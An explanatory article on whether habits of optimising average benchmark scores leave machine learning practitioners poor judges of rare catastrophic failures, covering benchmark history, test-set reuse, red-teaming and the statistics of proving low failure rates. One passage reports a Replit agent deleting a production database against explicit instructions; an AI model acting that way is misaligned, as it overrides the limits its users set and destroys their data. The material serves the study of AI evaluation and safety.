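# Benchmark-driven machine learning culture and worst-case safety reasoning

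## The claim that benchmark habits distort judgments about catastrophe

In machine learning, engineers fit programs to data instead of writing the rules by hand. Researchers compare these programs mostly on benchmarks, which are shared tasks with fixed data and a fixed scoring method. A benchmark usually includes a held-out test set, which researchers keep out of training and use only to measure performance. The score is nearly always an average over that set, such as the share of photographs a program labels correctly.

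Some writers on AI safety believe that years of raising average benchmark scores make practitioners systematically poor judges of catastrophic risk, because catastrophes come from rare or deliberately provoked failures that barely change an average. This habituation claim matters because the same people build the most capable AI systems and advise on whether to release them. Opponents answer that machine learning has its own tradition of studying worst cases, or that worst-case thinking is a bad guide. "Catastrophe" in this debate ranges from the deletion of a company database to human extinction, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

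### Two models and a misleading score

Suppose a company must choose between two models that do the same job. Model A makes a mistake on 1% of inputs, and each mistake costs 1 unit to fix. Model B makes that kind of mistake on only 0.5% of inputs, but on another 1 in 10,000 it does something that costs 10,000 units, such as wiping a customer's records.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
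| Accuracy | 99% | 99.49% |
| Expected cost per input | 0.01 | 1.005 |
| Mean cost over the worst 5% of inputs | 0.2 | 20.1 |
| Cost of the worst single error | 1 | 10,000 |

B is more accurate, making about half as many errors as A. But its expected loss is 0.005 × 1 + 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1.005 per input, roughly a hundred times that of A. About 99.5% of that loss comes from the one input in 10,000. People in this debate often loosely call losses heavy-tailed when extreme cases make up this much of the expected total.

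Accuracy and expected cost both measure average performance over inputs drawn from a given distribution, so averaging alone does not explain why choosing by accuracy leads to the wrong model. An accuracy score also gives every error the same weight, whatever the damage. In addition, the costly error is so rare that a test usually misses it. With 1,000 test items, the chance of seeing none is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. In the other 10% of cases, the costly error counts as one more mistake, so B has about six errors against A's ten and still looks better. To choose the right model, a company would need to weight errors by cost and would usually also need more than 1,000 test items.

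The tail is the rare, extreme part of a distribution of outcomes or losses. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) describes one direct measure of it, conditional value at risk, which averages the outcomes within a chosen worst slice, typically the worst 5%. This average is 0.2 for A and 20.1 for B. A percentile can miss the problem altogether. The cost at the 97.5th percentile is zero for both models because each handles more than 97.5% of inputs without a mistake. The choice of statistic also matters outside toy examples. The paper cites work by Turan and colleagues on older kinds of classifier, in which ranking by the mean plus or minus two standard deviations and ranking by the 97.5th percentile had a 94% probability of producing different top threes.

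Worst-case performance is performance on the most damaging input within a stated set of allowed inputs. It does not depend on how likely that input is, so it is the natural measure when someone is deliberately looking for the failure. An adversary who finds one input that makes B wipe records can send it repeatedly, at a cost of 10,000 each time, and the rate of 1 in 10,000, which describes ordinary users, no longer applies. The estimate can also become wrong without an adversary. If the company moves B to a market where the dangerous inputs are ten times as common (a distribution shift), the expected cost rises to about 10, but the old test result does not change.

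Errors like B's do occur. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Researchers mostly evaluate agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through software tools, by their mean success rate, which counts a harmless formatting error the same as a deleted file. The paper proposes a broader reliability score but leaves safety out of it and reports it separately, because averaging safety in would give a respectable score to an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

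### The four premises

The example concerns what scores can show. The habituation claim goes further, to what people come to believe, and it needs four premises to get there:

1. Benchmarks reward average-case performance.
2. Repeated feedback of this kind shapes practitioners' judgment.
3. Catastrophe lies in the tail, or in the hands of an adversary.
4. Practitioners therefore misjudge it.

The statement about benchmarks is the easiest to check, because the papers are published. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, read 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision between 2017 and 2021. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data. Only 53 used any other kind, and 26 reported error bars. The common metrics treated very different failures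 as equal. For example, missing a pedestrian on the pavement could count as much against a vision system as missing one crossing the road. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) criticises the field for still often judging work by benchmark numbers, although it makes the same criticism of formal guarantees in idealised settings.

Hutchinson and colleagues accept that a researcher who wants to know whether a learning algorithm generalises has good reason to average over held-out data. The problem arises when a developer treats the same number as evidence that a model is fit for a particular use. The first premise is therefore well supported as a description of research papers, but it does not by itself show that anyone has made a mistake.

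Testing whether feedback shapes judgment requires studying people. One could question the same practitioners early and late in their careers, or run laboratory experiments on learning from experience. One could also put identical questions about rare failures to machine learning researchers and to engineers from fields that punish such failures, but a difference between the professions would not show whether the work changed people or attracted people who already thought that way. The mechanism is plausible, since someone who runs ten separate 1,000-item tests on model B has a 37% chance of never seeing the costly error. But individual cases do not all fit the claim. Nicholas Carlini made his name by attacking machine learning systems, which is worst-case work, yet in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025) he reports that he now worries about the future of AI and did not five years earlier,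 so practice in finding failures had evidently not been enough to alarm him.

Evidence about where catastrophe lies could come from records of actual losses, which would show how much of the total the largest events account for, and from deliberate searches for failures that ordinary testing misses. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) instead argues that a highly capable system is a powerful optimiser and that, if its objective departs from human values, it will seek out edge cases and so turn "every deployment into a worst-case scenario". If that is right, the failure rate in testing would be a poor predictor of the rate in use. The conclusion depends on the system having such an objective, and much of the disagreement in this field is about whether it would.

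Another view is that the tail of a model's errors is the wrong place to look. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of industrial disasters and what they imply for AI, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) stress that accidents can happen through unforeseen interactions even when every component works to specification. They criticise the habit of equating benchmark results with safety, which supports part of the case. But they reject the concern with existential risk from hypothetical future systems, and they hold that the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were known beforehand, but that social, political and economic reasons kept people from acting on them.

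The last premise is an empirical claim that does not follow from the other three, since practitioners might correct for their habits. The direct test would compare their forecasts with what happens. That is impossible for an event that has never occurred, so researchers have to study rare failures that recur often enough to count. People who don't chase benchmark scores can make similar misjudgments. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, the safety community itself often assumed that resistance to adversarial attack would come naturally as systems became more capable. Benchmark habits don't easily explain this optimism, because the people who held it thought about catastrophe a good deal.

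### Three kinds of misjudgment

"Misjudge" can mean at least three things here: failing to notice a hazard, misestimating its probability, or choosing badly given the probability. People who make the habituation claim tend to conflate these errors, although they require different evidence and different remedies.

A company fails to notice the hazard in model B if nobody asks what its errors do, but a company that looks for hazards can still miss them. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model that used past spending as a stand-in for how ill each patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were explicitly worried about bias but did not see that their stand-in concealed it. An early form of the habituation claim concerns this kind of error. The Machine Intelligence Research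 Institute's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* observes that writers on the safety of advanced AI often appear to ask how a solution will work when they should ask how it will fail.

A company that knows B can wipe records may still underestimate the probability if it runs 1,000 items, sees no wiped records and concludes that the danger is negligible. Kroll and colleagues find a similar mistake in older industries, where organisations multiply together the small failure probabilities of separate components, sometimes relying on the manufacturer's claims, and then ignore the risk because the result is tiny. More testing and better statistics can help correct these estimates, but they do little for a hazard that no one has thought of.

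Finally, a company can know both expected costs and still release B because it tops the leaderboard. According to Kroll and colleagues, something similar happened at Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk department considered the possibility of rising interest rates and ran a stress test that exposed the bank's vulnerability to them, but the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. It collapsed about two and a half years later.

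In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, Rob Bensinger mainly faults machine learning researchers for bad decisions. He distinguishes conservative prediction from conservative decision-making using Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a toll bridge, where planners should assume half the expected traffic when forecasting revenue but ten times as much when designing the bridge. Bensinger then cites a survey from mid-2022 in which 48% of researchers who had recently published at two leading conferences gave a probability of 10% or more to an extremely bad long-term outcome from AI, such as human extinction. He argues that the field's behaviour does not fit those numbers. Taken at face value, they are evidence against any version of the habituation claim that says practitioners think the risk is close to zero. A commenter on the post doubts that they can be taken at face value, because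 only about 17% of those approached responded and an answer on a questionnaire may not reflect a settled belief. The commenter suspects that many researchers do not consider extinction among the possible outcomes. If so, their error is failing to notice the risk rather than making bad decisions about a risk they recognise, and the survey cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Who presses the claim, and the replies

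*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the contrast behind the claim. Navaie holds that alignment, the work of making AI systems act in keeping with human values and intentions, differs from mainstream AI research in two independent ways. The first, the capability profile, is that alignment researchers must show what nobody can make a system do, rather than demonstrate what it can do. The second, the risk profile, is that they must bound the worst outcomes when losses are heavy-tailed and data scarce, rather than optimise average performance. A study can meet one requirement and fail the other. Researchers who train a model for the worst case but report only their successes fail the first, while those who set out to show that a hazard is absent but report mean performance under attack fail the second. Navaie remarks that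 a success rate of 99.9% might count as excellent in most of AI, but that in alignment the remaining 0.1% could include an existential catastrophe.

Navaie writes about a field's standards and incentives rather than how its practitioners think. Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, comes closer to a mechanism. Security engineers have a security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail, because their daily work rewards it, and he wonders whether applied machine learning will ever reward it in the same way. Yudkowsky has argued for longest that AI researchers need a similar habit. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, which sets out his case, advises them to presume that any new safety scheme is flawed until it has survived sustained attack. But he does not base his explanation of complacency on benchmarks. According to the summary in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, the book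 he wrote with Nate Soares lists causes that include the prospect of riches and glory and the ordinary human tendency to expect things to go well, either of which could produce the same behaviour in someone who had never worked with benchmarks.

The claim has met three main replies. The first is that machine learning researchers study worst cases themselves. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) classifies a model as unsafe if its mean error is low but its losses have a heavy upper tail, as in the example of model B. Rabanser and colleagues published their critique of average scores at one of the field's main conferences. This work refutes the idea that training in the field makes people unable to see the problem. A weaker claim about most researchers could still be true, since perhaps only a few specialists study worst cases. In Navaie's pilot audit of ten alignment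 papers, only those on robustness and on deliberate attempts to break models reported worst-case results.

Another reply is that AI is unlike computer security. Quintin Pope, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, sees no reason why intuitions from that field should predict which alignment research will be hard or valuable. If he is right, a practitioner who lacks those intuitions may be at no disadvantage.

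The remaining reply is that worst-case thinking itself distorts judgment by inflating fear. People remember the systems that attackers broke and forget the far larger number that withstood attack, and a false alarm has few consequences for the person who raised it. In a related tendency that psychologists call probability neglect, people react to how bad an outcome is but give little weight to how likely it is. This could mislead someone choosing between the two models. If B's rare error cost 10 instead of 10,000, its expected cost would be 0.006 per input against A's 0.01, so B would be the better choice, but someone who compared only the worst errors would still reject it.

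## How the held-out test became machine learning's standard of evidence

Researchers in speech and language took up the held-out test to answer an accusation of hype from John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories who had supervised the team that developed the transistor. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the engineer who did most to answer Pierce, recounts the dispute. In 1966 a committee chaired by Pierce persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later he wrote to an acoustics journal that most people in speech recognition behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He complained that they built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody learned anything definite from the money spent. For the next decade or so, most American groups kept to very limited problems, such as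 recognising isolated words from a small vocabulary, or stayed out of the field.

### An answer to the sceptics

Fred Jelinek led the main exception. He joined IBM in 1972. Jelinek (2009) recalled that the company had gone into speech recognition because it feared that computers would soon be fast enough for every existing purpose, and it wanted a new use that needed a lot of computing. His group compared rival algorithms on the same training and test data and scored them automatically by a fixed rule. This met Pierce's objection without a scientific theory of speech, because anyone could see whether a change had reduced the errors.

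In 1986 Charles Wayne started a speech programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and turned the comparison into a contest between research groups, which all worked on the same data and accepted the same automatic score. In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, Church (2017) calls this emphasis on evaluation "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and holds that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. Many researchers complained at first that they felt back in kindergarten. But Church remembers, in a passage quoted in Hardt and Recht's (2021) machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, that people who had objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour. The habituation claim is about this kind of constant feedback, but the anecdote is evidence only of how much people used the score, not of how they judged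 dangers that it left out.

The arrangement became known as the Common Task Framework. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) summarizes it as a public training set with the correct answers attached, competitors who each try to derive a rule for predicting the answers, and a referee who scores the rules. The framework took time to spread. *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems* (1989), reporting on a December 1988 meeting, complains that language researchers agreed on few training or test sets, and that even groups that evaluated their systems often compared a system only with its own earlier version. According to *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s but had become standard a decade later.

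The technique was older than Wayne's programme. Hardt and Recht trace the first machine learning benchmark to 1959, when Bill Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Laboratories began building a set of 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people. Another researcher, Woody Bledsoe, trained a program on 40 of the writers, tested it on the other ten and got about 60% of the characters wrong. A rival using the same split reduced the error to 41.7%. But Highleyman had to post the data on punch cards, and fewer than twenty copies may have existed.

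Later datasets spread more easily. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits released in 1998, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in its usual version. Yann LeCun, one of its creators, kept a leaderboard on his website. In the ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A deep neural network won by a wide margin in 2012, which helped to start the current era of deep learning. Beating the best existing score has since become the "iron rule" for justifying a new method, a phrase that *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) takes from Hardt.

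### What the score estimates

In its original form the procedure has four steps:

1. The organisers collect examples with correct answers and split them into a training set and a test set.
2. Competitors build models from the training set by any means they like.
3. A referee runs each finished model once on the hidden test set and averages its errors.
4. The referee ranks the models by that average.

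Nobody has to explain why a model works, because the score rests on sampling alone. Let the loss ℓ on one item be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a model f and a test set of n items, the score is

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an item and yᵢ its correct answer. Researchers want to know the expected loss R(f), which is the average the model would reach on an endless supply of new items from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together let a researcher treat the score as an estimate of it. The test data must be independent of the model, the items must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them.

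Under these conditions, each item is like one respondent in a random poll. The expected loss on any single item is R(f), so the expected average loss is also R(f). Because the draws are independent, chance deviations on different items tend to cancel, and the typical gap between the average loss and R(f) shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If a model's true error rate is 1%, its measured error rate on a 10,000-item test is typically off by about 0.1 percentage points.

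That holds for any model, however complicated, which explains much of the method's appeal. But 0.1 percentage points is ten times the rate of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses. It can also exceed the differences that decide a ranking. In February 1999 the two best methods on LeCun's leaderboard had error rates of 0.7% and 0.8%, a difference of ten mistakes on 10,000 images. Chance alone typically moves a count of 70 or 80 by eight or nine.

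Dataset builders can ensure that training and test data come from the same distribution by choosing what goes into each. In the data behind MNIST, US Census Bureau employees had originally written the training digits and high school students the test digits. A model trained on one group and tested on the other would have faced a distribution shift. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups and split them again, which made the test score a sound estimate of average error. It also meant the test no longer measured how well a model handles digits from a new population of writers.

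TIMIT, the speech dataset from Wayne's programme, had a similar gap. Its makers recorded a few speakers with foreign accents or severe speech or hearing abnormalities but left these recordings off the published disc. Of the 630 speakers they included, 70% were men and 578 were white. Hardt and Recht find it unsurprising that early speech recognisers had marked demographic and racial biases. A low average error on TIMIT measured performance only for people who resembled its speakers, and nobody could tell from the score alone who was missing.

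### What reuse does to the guarantee

The condition that models be independent of the test data also fails in practice. Textbooks advise researchers not to use the test set until the end of a project. But popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations, and designers look at earlier scores before they build the next model.

Repeated testing does little harm unless the scores influence which models are tested next. If researchers fix k models in advance and test them all on n items, the largest error among the k scores is only on the order of √(log k / n). But a designer who sees each score before choosing the next model can inflate the final score by an amount on the order of √(k/n). Hardt and Recht also prove a nearly matching upper bound, so the error can't be much larger than this, though the bound becomes useless as k approaches n.

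In the proof, 1,000 programs answer a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions at random, so each has a true accuracy of 50%. The luckiest will score about 51.6%. The designer then keeps only the programs that scored above 50%, roughly half of them, and has them vote on each question. The committee will score about 57% on this test, or about 71% if the designer starts with 10,000 random programs. It does better only because the scores revealed information about this test's answers, so on new questions it will still be right half the time.

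A competition can limit how much entrants learn about the test set from their scores. Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning contests, ranks entrants on one secret test set during the contest and picks the winner on another that nobody has used. Hardt and Recht also describe an algorithm called the Ladder, which publishes a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin. The error in the reported best score then grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries, because the designer learns nothing new from most attempts.

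### New test sets for old benchmarks

Most benchmarks had no such protection, so by 2019 it was reasonable to suspect that some of the progress reported over the years was not real. Recht and colleagues checked ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. They built new test sets, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could, and ran many published models from different years on both the old and the new images. For MNIST, researchers could use 50,000 digits from the original test set that had dropped out of general use and that hardly anyone had tested on.

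Hardt and Recht report that every model did substantially worse on the new images, but a model that was better on the old test was nearly always better on the new one. Plotted against each other, the old and new accuracies fell close to a rising straight line.

The two results together make overfitting to the test set an unlikely explanation for the drop. Overfitting should have made newer models lose the most accuracy, because they had more opportunity to benefit from leaked information, but on CIFAR-10 the more accurate models lost less. A small distribution shift is the more likely cause. Even a careful attempt to repeat the same procedure produced images different enough to lower every model's accuracy. The results strongly support using a benchmark to decide which of two methods is better. They are also evidence against expecting a model that scores 95% on a test to be 95% accurate in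 use, since real deployments differ from the test far more than the new images differed from the old.

The ranking that held up on the new test was also based on accuracy, so the record-wiping model B would beat model A on both the old test and the new one. Replication protects against luck and leaked answers, but not against a score that measures the wrong thing.

Hardt and Recht offer two partial explanations for why heavy reuse of test sets did so little damage. Researchers train similar models, which tend to get the same items right and wrong, so thousands of models amount to far fewer independent attempts. They also publish mainly when they clearly beat the previous best result, which works a little like the Ladder. Neither explanation would apply to someone deliberately trying to exploit the test, as in the trick with the random programs.

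Supporters of the habituation claim seldom mention that this history gave researchers some reason to discount worst-case bounds. For decades statisticians warned practitioners about reusing test data, practitioners ignored them, and the worst case did not arrive. A researcher could easily conclude that worst-case bounds matter only to theorists. That conclusion was reasonable for ordinary model comparison, so reaching it need not have been a failure of judgment, but it would be a poor one for settings with an adversary. The replications can't show whether many researchers reached it.

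### The case for benchmarks and the case against

Hardt defends benchmarks in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He accepts the standard complaints that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming, reproduce social biases and rely on badly paid labour, but argues that model rankings hold up far beyond the original data. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks and that absolute scores don't carry over, even between similar datasets.

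The method also changed how the field worked. Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science*, calls the Common Task Framework the "crucial but unappreciated methodology" behind the success of predictive modelling. Liberman says it let newcomers in by giving them a clear task and the data to attempt it, and showed sponsors steady progress even when there was no product to sell. Speech recognition and translation came to work well enough for many uses through decades of small improvements rather than any single breakthrough. In later work, Donoho argues that shared data, shared code and open competition let researchers build on each other's results with hardly any coordination.

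Recht's reply to that argument, quoted by Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, is less flattering. He likens the field to a huge genetic algorithm that pursues goals where gradual improvement is possible and ignores the others. Gradual improvement is often impossible when the goal is to prevent a catastrophe, because two models that have never caused one get the same score, even if one of them has only been lucky. Lotfi and colleagues add that benchmark scores tracked real progress when the question was whether machines could do intelligent things, but that nobody has yet shown the same for safety.

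Raji and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that benchmarks can lack what psychologists call construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it claims to measure. The original shared tasks were narrow and practical, such as transcribing speech, so people could check directly whether the data resembled the job. People later treated ImageNet as a test of visual understanding and GLUE, a collection of language exercises, as a test of language understanding in general. Raji and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can represent such a broad ability, and that the makers of these benchmarks chose tasks largely because they were available, without a theory of the ability in question. Wayne had introduced this method of testing to stop inflated claims, but it was now leading to them. Raji and colleagues do not deny that benchmarks are useful, and their objection is compatible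 with Hardt's evidence, because a ranking can be stable even when people are wrong about which ability it measures.

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow validity theory from educational testing, where a score supports a conclusion only when combined with stated assumptions. A researcher first states the exact conclusion, then lists the assumptions it depends on, gathers evidence for and against each, and narrows the conclusion to fit. Researchers need only the three sampling conditions to interpret a score as average error on similar data. To treat it as evidence that a system is safe to release, they also need assumptions about users' inputs, adversaries and the harm each error causes. Enlarging the test set doesn't establish any of these additional assumptions.

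### Testing general-purpose models

Even the weaker reading is harder to defend for the models that companies released in 2025 and 2026. Under the Common Task Framework, everyone trained on the same data. Developers now train on enormous amounts of data scraped from the web, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it included the test questions or similar ones. Hardt compares the result to ranking students who have prepared for an exam to different degrees. He suggests training every model briefly on the same relevant material before testing it. This makes the comparison fairer but does not show how the released version will behave.

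General-purpose models are also no longer tested on a single task. One model may write code, answer medical questions and summarise contracts, so evaluators average its results over many tasks, and the choice of tasks can decide the winner. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) compared about 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners. For the top three or the top five, almost 60 of the 70 selections gave different orders. Hardt reports that adding weak models to some popular multi-task benchmarks can also change the order of the leaders. Stable rankings, the best-supported product of the old method, are therefore much less secure for general-purpose models.

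Essays and long proofs written by a model are hard to grade because no answer key exists and, on difficult work, human graders may have less expertise than the model. Developers increasingly use other models as judges, but these judges are biased towards their own output. Statisticians can correct for that bias with a sample of human judgments. But according to Hardt, when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

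Some leaderboards also break the rule that every competitor takes the same test on the same terms. Lotfi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which found that undisclosed private testing benefited a handful of providers. A company that tries many versions in private and publishes only the best gains from luck, like someone who reports only the best of the 1,000 random programs.

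Lotfi and colleagues write that by the middle of 2026, models had come close to the maximum score on most leading benchmarks. They cite a review of sixty language-model benchmarks that found this to be the norm, and they observe that the field usually responds by building a harder benchmark. MNIST reached that stage long ago. The best methods now classify about 99.87% of its 10,000 test images correctly, which leaves about 13 mistakes. So few mistakes don't help much to distinguish one method from another, and researchers who only want to rank methods have little reason to study them, but someone deciding whether to trust the system with cheques or prescriptions would want to start with them.

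A separate practice of looking for worst-case failures has grown up alongside benchmarks. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and distinguished benchmarking, which typically reports averages, from what AI safety researchers call "evals", which often look for the worst case. The best-known example is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Red-teamers choose inputs that are likely to cause trouble instead of sampling at random, so a success proves that a failure is possible but doesn't show how often ordinary users will meet it. If they find nothing, the result depends on how hard and how skilfully they searched, and no formula like 1/√n converts that effort into a margin of error.

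## How much testing a claim of rare failure needs

When testers draw inputs at random and see no failure, they can still put an upper limit on how often the system fails. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of inputs. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out solves

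(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

A run of 1,000 items without a failure therefore leaves open a failure rate of up to 0.3%, and a clean run of 10,000 leaves open up to 0.03%, or one in 3,333. Model B from the opening example, which wipes a customer's records once in 10,000 inputs, could pass even the larger test. If each wipe counts as a loss of 10,000 units, passing that test is still consistent with an expected loss of 3 units per input, 300 times the loss from model A. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 items without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure.

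The 95% describes the test, not the system being tested. A system with a failure rate above 3/n would pass less than 5% of the time. To estimate the probability that this system is safe, an assessor also needs an estimate of that probability from before the test.

### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation commonly sets a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for a critical system. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers this reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion failure-free hours to show that a system meets the target, or about 340,000 years of running a single copy.

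In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA asked in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* whether a better method could avoid the wait. They used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this target fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait to 114 years, but cost rarely allows more than ten.

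Developers normally repair a program each time it fails, and a reliability growth model predicts its future reliability from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data on six programs. In one of them, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, a version handling ten inputs a second would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

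Redundancy helps less when different versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose separate teams write three versions, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independent failures would produce. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens because some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

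Testers can't easily detect this dependence in a very reliable system. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing will probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumes independence will calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute independence but can never establish it at the level that life-critical software needs.

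Their argument is about what anyone can demonstrate, though the software itself might be perfect. It also has an exception for systems that testers can run much faster than they run in use. A system that receives one input a day but can be tested at ten inputs a second would need only about 1.3 years of testing. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

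### What prior evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. They first consider someone who knows nothing and treats every rate λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, this person's belief in each rate is proportional to e^(−λt₀). A system with rate λ survives a further t hours with probability e^(−λt), and averaging over the possible rates gives

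P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the assessor should expect an even chance of another 1,000 and can be 95% confident of only about 53 more.

Real assessors know something about the developers and their methods, so they can start from a more favourable belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but the test lasts only 1,000. To accept the system after a clean test, an assessor must already have given it a 46% chance of running for a million hours. The test adds only four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence comes from the starting belief.

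A strong starting belief needs its own evidence, which is also scarce. If a development method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and the assessor began with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short, even if it closely resembles the earlier ones. Mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong about the world. Littlewood and Strigini find that combining a good record with a long clean test raises confidence somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

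*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies how to reason cautiously when an expert is not fully confident in a claim. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in a million uses but can say nothing about the remaining 1%. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong, so the overall chance of failure on the next use could be just over 1%. The expert's doubt contributes about 10,000 times as much to that figure as the failure rate the expert believes in.

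In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after about twenty years and considered their basic message still valid. They rejected the common reading that they had set one numerical limit for all software, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. By then, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. With longer tests, other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that checks the answers recognises every failure. If the checker misses half of the failures, the bound after n apparently clean tests doubles to 6/n.

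### The driverless-car record

Driverless cars are a public example, and their failure rate can be compared with that of American drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to support various claims about deaths. They assumed 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

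| Claim about the death rate, at 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| No higher than for human drivers, if the test has no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | About 400 years |
| Lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 5 billion | About 225 years |

The 275 million miles come from the rule of three. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance, so it would have only a 5% chance of finishing without a death. To have an 80% chance, it would need to be about 13 times as safe. Even a test of 5 billion miles has only a 50% chance of showing that a fleet is 20% safer when it is.

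Less serious failures are easier to count. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a reply on an engineering mailing list, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will still protect people when software is driving. About 1 million miles of driving would then be enough. The method works if driverless crashes are about as likely to kill as crashes with human drivers, but software could have fewer minor collisions and still make occasional errors at high speed.

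By March 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had accumulated 220.6 million miles without a human driver. It reported 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, and 94% fewer involving serious injury or death, or roughly three such crashes instead of fifty. The company did not report fatal crashes separately because it considered its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Ten years after the RAND study, Waymo had strong evidence about injuries but had not yet driven the minimum distance needed for a claim about deaths.

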